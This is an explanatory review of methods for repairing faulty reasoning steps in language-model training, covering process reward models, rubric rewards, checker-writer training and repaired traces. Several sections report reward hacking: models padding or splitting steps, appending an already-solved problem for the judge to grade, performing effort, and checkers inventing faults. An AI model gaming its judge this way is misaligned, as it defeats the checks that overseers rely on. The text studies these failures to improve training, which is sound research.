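A check of the final answer can't separate a sound trace from one whose faulty steps happen to lead to the right result, so repairing those steps takes another source of information. It can be a judge that grades steps during reinforcement learning, as with FAPO's penalty for flawed right answers. It can also be a stronger model that corrects or demonstrates steps, or a set of questions on which the faulty method fails. (Consensus cleaning acts earlier, on the traces the student imitates. Rewards for causal importance or sufficiency make answers depend more on the trace but don't check whether it is valid.)

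Estimates of how much needs repair differ widely. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), which used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each MATH-500 solution with a reference, reports that right answers hardly ever occur with invalid reasoning. But in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model judge about 1,000 solutions that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model produced for harder problems. Half of the 388 solutions with right answers contained at least one wrong step.

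### Rewards from a step judge

A process reward depends on the quality of the intermediate steps. It often comes from a process reward model (PRM), a language model that scores each step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) scores a solution by the probability that every step is correct. If a PRM gives each of ten steps a 98% chance of being correct, and the chances are independent, the solution scores about 82%. If it gives one of those steps 20% instead, the score drops to about 17%.

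Poorly filtered training data can weaken the judge too. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) compares two ways of filtering the traces used to train a judge to check solutions. One filter kept 65,000 traces whose verdicts matched the known label for each step. The other checked only the final answer and the final verdict, and kept 128,000. The judge trained on the larger set was substantially worse.

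In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a process reward model (PRM) in the obvious way, by adding its average step score to the outcome reward. Compared with plain GRPO, the combined reward lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 49.9% to 47.3% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 23.6% to 15.7% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The Qwen model had learned to write long, repetitive traces, because extra steps that the PRM scored highly raised the average.

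This is reward hacking, which means raising a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. A model can do this just by changing the number of steps. If the reward is the share of correct steps, a trace with one faulty step in four scores 75%. Splitting the other three steps into nine trivial ones raises the score to 90% without changing the argument. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports this kind of splitting and also the opposite, in which models put a whole solution into one step so that a single favorable verdict earned full marks. In the worst case, models appended an unrelated problem that they had already solved. The judge graded that problem instead, and test accuracy fell almost to zero while the training reward reached its maximum.

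Developers can watch for such tricks by also grading the responses with a stronger judge that isn't used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a judge that is always too generous by the same amount can't make one score rise while the other falls, so diverging scores are a warning sign. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this divergence outside mathematics. Some of the affected models still did almost as well on a general benchmark, possibly because the model grading it also gave higher scores for the same habits.

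DeepSeek's developers gave reward hacking as one reason for not using process reward models in R1's training. They also found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether one is correct, since automatic labels are unreliable and human labeling doesn't scale. Retraining the reward model as the model changed would have taken more resources and complicated the training.

### Filtering the right answers

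Ye and colleagues did better when they used the PRM only to choose training examples. Their method, PROF, samples more responses than it needs, ranks the correct ones by average step score, and drops the lowest. It also drops correct responses with only one step or too many steps. The reward depends only on the answer, so a high PRM score doesn't increase a response's reward, although it does help the response pass the filter.

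They tested the ranking on 2,000 solutions from the untrained Qwen model. Claude judged 26.3% of the solutions with right answers to be flawed. Dropping the lower-ranked half removed 65.9% of the flawed ones, compared with about 50% if half were dropped at random, so the PRM helped only moderately. About 18% of the remaining solutions with right answers would still be flawed.

After training, PROF's average accuracy was 51.7%, about two points above plain GRPO's. Claude found flaws in 6% of PROF's correct answers and 8% of GRPO's, down from 26.3% before training. Most of that drop therefore seems to have come with the outcome reward alone, though the audits before and after training may have covered different questions.

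PROF can't drop right answers with faulty steps when a question has too few right answers. It keeps equal numbers of right and wrong responses where possible, so if it samples 16 and keeps 8, the target is four of each. When four or fewer are right, it keeps them all, including any with faulty steps. This happens on hard questions, where right answers most often contain faulty steps. Even so, PROF's accuracy gain over GRPO was largest on the harder benchmark problems. The extra sampling and scoring add computation to each round of training.

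### Marking schemes for miracle steps

Some faults are easier to detect with a marking scheme written for the specific problem. Mang and colleagues designed theirs with "miracle steps" in mind, where a solution jumps to the right result without deriving it. They suspected that the model partly remembers the answers. When they made it answer without writing out its reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most probable candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other faults. This is only a correlation, but remembering the answers would explain how a model can reach the right one after a failed derivation.

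Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, listing what a sound solution must establish. A 4-billion-parameter model then learned to score solutions from 0 to 10 against the rubric, and this score replaced the outcome reward. The table shows how many solutions from models trained with each reward reached the right answer through flawed reasoning.

| Fault | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
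| Unchecked precondition | 232 | 113 |
| Unproven assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Miracle step | 175 | 50 |
| Error that can't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Mang and colleagues attribute the increase in the last row to longer derivations, which leave more room for small slips. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores used to train the small judge, and decided which final solutions were sound. The trained model could therefore have picked up Gemini's blind spots, and the evaluation would not detect them. This is less worrying because human annotators generally agreed with Gemini's verdicts and found no bias toward the rubric-trained model. The small judge was much less reliable. It detected flawed solutions better than a general PRM did, but 17.6% of the solutions it gave full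 marks were flawed. It also stayed fixed during training, so it could undervalue valid methods that the model discovered later.

A single rubric score for the whole response still rewards its good and bad steps equally. Xie and colleagues instead attach each rubric item to a particular step and reward only that step's tokens. This method averaged 72.5% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 69.0% for a whole-response rubric and 67.3% for an outcome reward in a similar setup. The whole-response rubric also encouraged displays of effort, raising the number of self-correcting phrases per response from 0.9 before training to 25.4, compared with 14.8 under step-by-step scoring.

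An audit of answers to the 30 problems of AIME 2025 gives only thin evidence that step-by-step rewards make reasoning more valid. The reasoning was sound behind all 14 correct answers from the model trained with step-by-step rewards, and behind 10 of 12 from the model trained with a whole-response rubric. But it was also sound behind all four of the untrained model's correct answers, and the audit didn't include a model trained on outcomes alone. *PRIME* (2026) compares outcome-only training with a reward that also requires consistent reasoning. Average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 41.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model, but accuracy doesn't measure whether the steps improved.

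### Better answers, worse traces

Rewarding steps can make traces less valid. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K. Their process reward was the share of steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for traces more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

| Reward | Right answers (%) | Valid traces (%) |
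|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 56 |
| Outcome only | 53.8 | 40 |
| Process only | 63.7 | 22 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1 | 60 |

According to the paper's abstract, the process reward led to more valid steps, but the model trained only on that reward had the least valid traces of all. It tended to write far more steps than the reference solution, and its steps often contradicted each other. Each matching step was rewarded separately, so the reward did little to make the steps consistent. Traces were much better when a small outcome reward was added, but a mixture of 10% process and 90% outcome reward gave only 49.3% correct answers, fewer than either reward alone.

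These were single training runs, and the validity figures cover just 45 questions, so the ranking could change if the experiment were repeated. The matching rule may also give a student no credit for its steps if it solves the problem by a different valid method.

### Training the checker with the solver

A fixed judge becomes easier to fool as the solver improves. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by training a proof checker and a proof writer in turn. Mathematicians first graded a sample of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The checker received a higher reward the closer its grade was to theirs.

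A checker could earn that reward by giving a bad proof the right grade while inventing the faults that supposedly justified it. DeepSeek therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the reported faults were real, and multiplied the first checker's reward by the second checker's score. The second checker's average quality score for the first checker's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the first checker's grades remained equally accurate.

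The proof writer must also assess its own work. If its output has the right format, it earns

reward = 0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × accuracy of its own grade × quality of its self-assessment

A model that writes a fatally flawed proof receives a reward of 0.24 if it explains the flaw well and nothing if it calls the proof perfect. For a proof worth 0.5, it receives up to 0.62 for an honest assessment and at most 0.50 for claiming the proof is perfect. Assessing a flawed proof honestly therefore increases the reward, but fixing the proof increases it more.

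As the writer improved, its proofs became harder to grade, and DeepSeek used them as new training data for the checker. DeepSeek ran the checker many times on each proof and used the second checker to confirm any faults the first reported. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human graders entirely.

Experts graded the finished model's best proofs, which is a more convincing test of the steps than grading by another model. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These results required a lot of computation, since for each problem the model started with 64 proofs and 64 checks of each, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

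The contest results don't isolate the effect of the training method, because they also include the effect of extensive searching. The proof writer starts from the checker's weights, so both may miss the same errors. In these problems the proof is the answer, so the whole solution has to be graded anyway. Extending the method to ordinary questions would mean grading the whole solution even when a program could check the final number with very little compute.

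### Repairing the student's own attempt

Showing a model the correct solution is an easier way to supply information about the steps, but the model may copy conclusions without justifying them. In *Learning from Repaired Reasoning* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 71.7% of AIME 2024 problems by itself and 99.2% when given a worked solution. The 99.2% fell to 75.8% after excluding correct answers that took a necessary result from the solution without justifying it. In one trace, the model wrote a question about where the number 56 came from, then used the number because it was in the reference solution.

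Shen and colleagues therefore start from the student's own failed attempt. Suppose a student adds 27 and 38, forgets the carry and gets 55.

1. A stronger model finds the earliest substantive error and writes a corrected step that continues the student's approach, here 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 for the tens.
2. The student continues from the corrected step without seeing the reference solution. If it reaches 65, the method accepts the repair. If not, the stronger model looks for another error in the new text.
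3. A frozen copy of the original student reads the diagnosis and predicts each token of the faulty step. The student learns to match these predictions without seeing the diagnosis. It also gets lighter guidance on the valid steps before the error.

If the repairs fail, the frozen copy reads the full reference solution instead. On 100 failed attempts, the student reached the right answer after one repair in 51 cases, within two in 85 and within three in 95. Training with up to two repairs gave the best results. The smallest student (1.7 billion parameters) averaged 44.2% on three competitions, compared with 40.3% when the frozen copy always read the reference solution. Without testing whether the student could continue from each repair, the average was 40.6%, so that test seems to account for most of the gain.

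The evidence that the steps improved is mostly indirect. Shen and colleagues found that, where the original student had gone wrong, their trained student's predictions were 4.1% closer than the reference-trained student's to those of a copy that had read the diagnosis. They also gave 4-billion-parameter students the valid beginning of a failed solution. Their student finished correctly 54.8% of the time, compared with 46.5% for the reference-trained student and 30.3% for the original model.

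The method is poorly suited to faulty steps that still lead to the right answer. It diagnoses only wrong answers, so a student that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes never gets a diagnosis. A repair that contains such a fault would also pass, because the method accepts a repair if its final answer is right. Diagnosing right answers too would not be enough, since the student would probably reach the right answer again whether or not the repair was sound.

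### Rewarding similarity to an expert

Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, reward each step for resembling an expert's. They took DeepSeek-R1's solutions to about 1,000 difficult problems and split them into numbered steps. The student sees the problem and the expert's first few steps, reasons privately, and then writes the next step. Its reward is

similarity = 2M ÷ T

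where M is the amount of text that matches the expert's step, in order, and T is the combined length of the two steps. The student can therefore learn from problems that it never solves, because a partly matching step still earns something.

The method helped where ordinary two-stage training failed. The student, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged 24.6% on four mathematics benchmarks before training. Imitating R1's written solutions lowered this to 16.3%, and outcome rewards afterward raised it only to 17.4%. Outcome rewards alone gave 24.5%. Rewarding similarity gave 27.6%, and adding outcome rewards afterward raised that to 28.3%.

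However, similar text can have a different meaning. If the expert writes "48 × 5 = 240" and the student writes "48 × 5 = 340", 11 of the 12 characters match and the student gets a reward of 0.92. If the expert wrongly writes 340, a student that copies it gets 1 and a student that corrects it gets 0.92. GRPO compares responses with each other, so it would reinforce the copied error and discourage the correction.

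Deng and colleagues use expert solutions with correct final answers and acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of those solutions. Selecting solutions by their answers doesn't remove faulty steps that still lead to the correct answer, so the student can learn these from the expert as it would through imitation. The reward also doesn't cover the private reasoning before each step. Deng and colleagues' main results measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the steps became more valid.

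### Questions on which the fault fails

When a faulty step still leads to correct answers, changing the questions can make it produce wrong ones, and an ordinary outcome reward can then remove it. This is easy to do for the method of simplifying fractions by crossing out a shared digit. There are 360 proper fractions made of two-digit numbers without zeros in which the last digit of the numerator is the first digit of the denominator. Crossing out the shared digit works on only four of them: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. On a random selection of these fractions, the method would fail about 99% of the time.

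Each kind of fault needs a different variation of the problems. A student that divides by x without checking needs problems in which x can be zero, and one that assumes the largest triangle is equilateral needs problems in which it isn't. If miracle steps come from remembered answers, new numbers in familiar problems should expose them. The main difficulty is finding out which faults the student has and writing problems that it can still solve by the sound method.

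Making questions harder without targeting a particular fault could backfire. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that outcome rewards encourage shortcuts on advanced science questions, because guessing an answer and checking it sometimes earns a reward, while giving up never does. Increasing the number of possible answers doesn't fully solve the problem either. The model that Chen, Zhou and Zhang trained on puzzles with 256 possible answers still gave sound reasoning for fewer than half of the puzzles.

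Zhang's programming experiment is a close parallel. Its stricter tests hardly improved accuracy on new tasks, so removing the reward for a fault may do little for general ability. To test the effect of varied questions directly, researchers could train two copies of a student that has learned to simplify fractions by crossing out matching digits. One copy would train only on fractions where this gives the right answer, and the other on a mix of fractions where it does and fractions where it doesn't. The researchers would then count how often each copy still crosses out the sixes in 16/64.

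### One faulty step under three rewards

Suppose the question is 16/64 + 1/2, and a student writes this trace:

1. Cross out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.
2. Rewrite 1/2 as 2/4.
3. Add 1/4 and 2/4 to get 3/4.

The answer is right and only the first step is faulty. The student writes three other responses, all of which simplify 16/64 properly. One reaches 3/4, and the other two make a mistake in the last step and answer 3/8. The table shows the advantage GRPO gives each step of the first trace.

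| Reward | Step 1 (faulty) | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Share of valid steps | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Outcome plus separate step scores | −0.73 | +1.00 | +2.00 |

The outcome reward reinforces crossing out the sixes. The second reward gives the trace 2/3, the same as the two responses with wrong answers, so it discourages the valid steps along with the faulty one. The third follows Xie and colleagues' formula, with a simple score of 1 for a valid step and 0 for a faulty one. It compares each step with the corresponding step in the other responses and adds the result to the outcome advantage. Since the other three responses have a valid first step, crossing out the sixes gets an advantage of 1 − 1.73 = −0.73.

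This works only if the student sometimes simplifies the fraction properly. If all four responses cross out the sixes, they all get the same score for step 1, the comparison adds nothing, and the faulty step in each right answer gets +1.00 again. This could happen to a student whose teacher always crossed out digits, and training would then reinforce the fault even if the judge recognized it every time. Penalizing the step without comparing responses can cause other problems. When Xie and colleagues removed the comparison, their model began writing its solutions as a single step and its average accuracy fell from 72.5% to 56.8%. A student that never simplifies the fraction properly would need to see the valid step, for example in a corrected trace, before this kind of reward could reinforce it.
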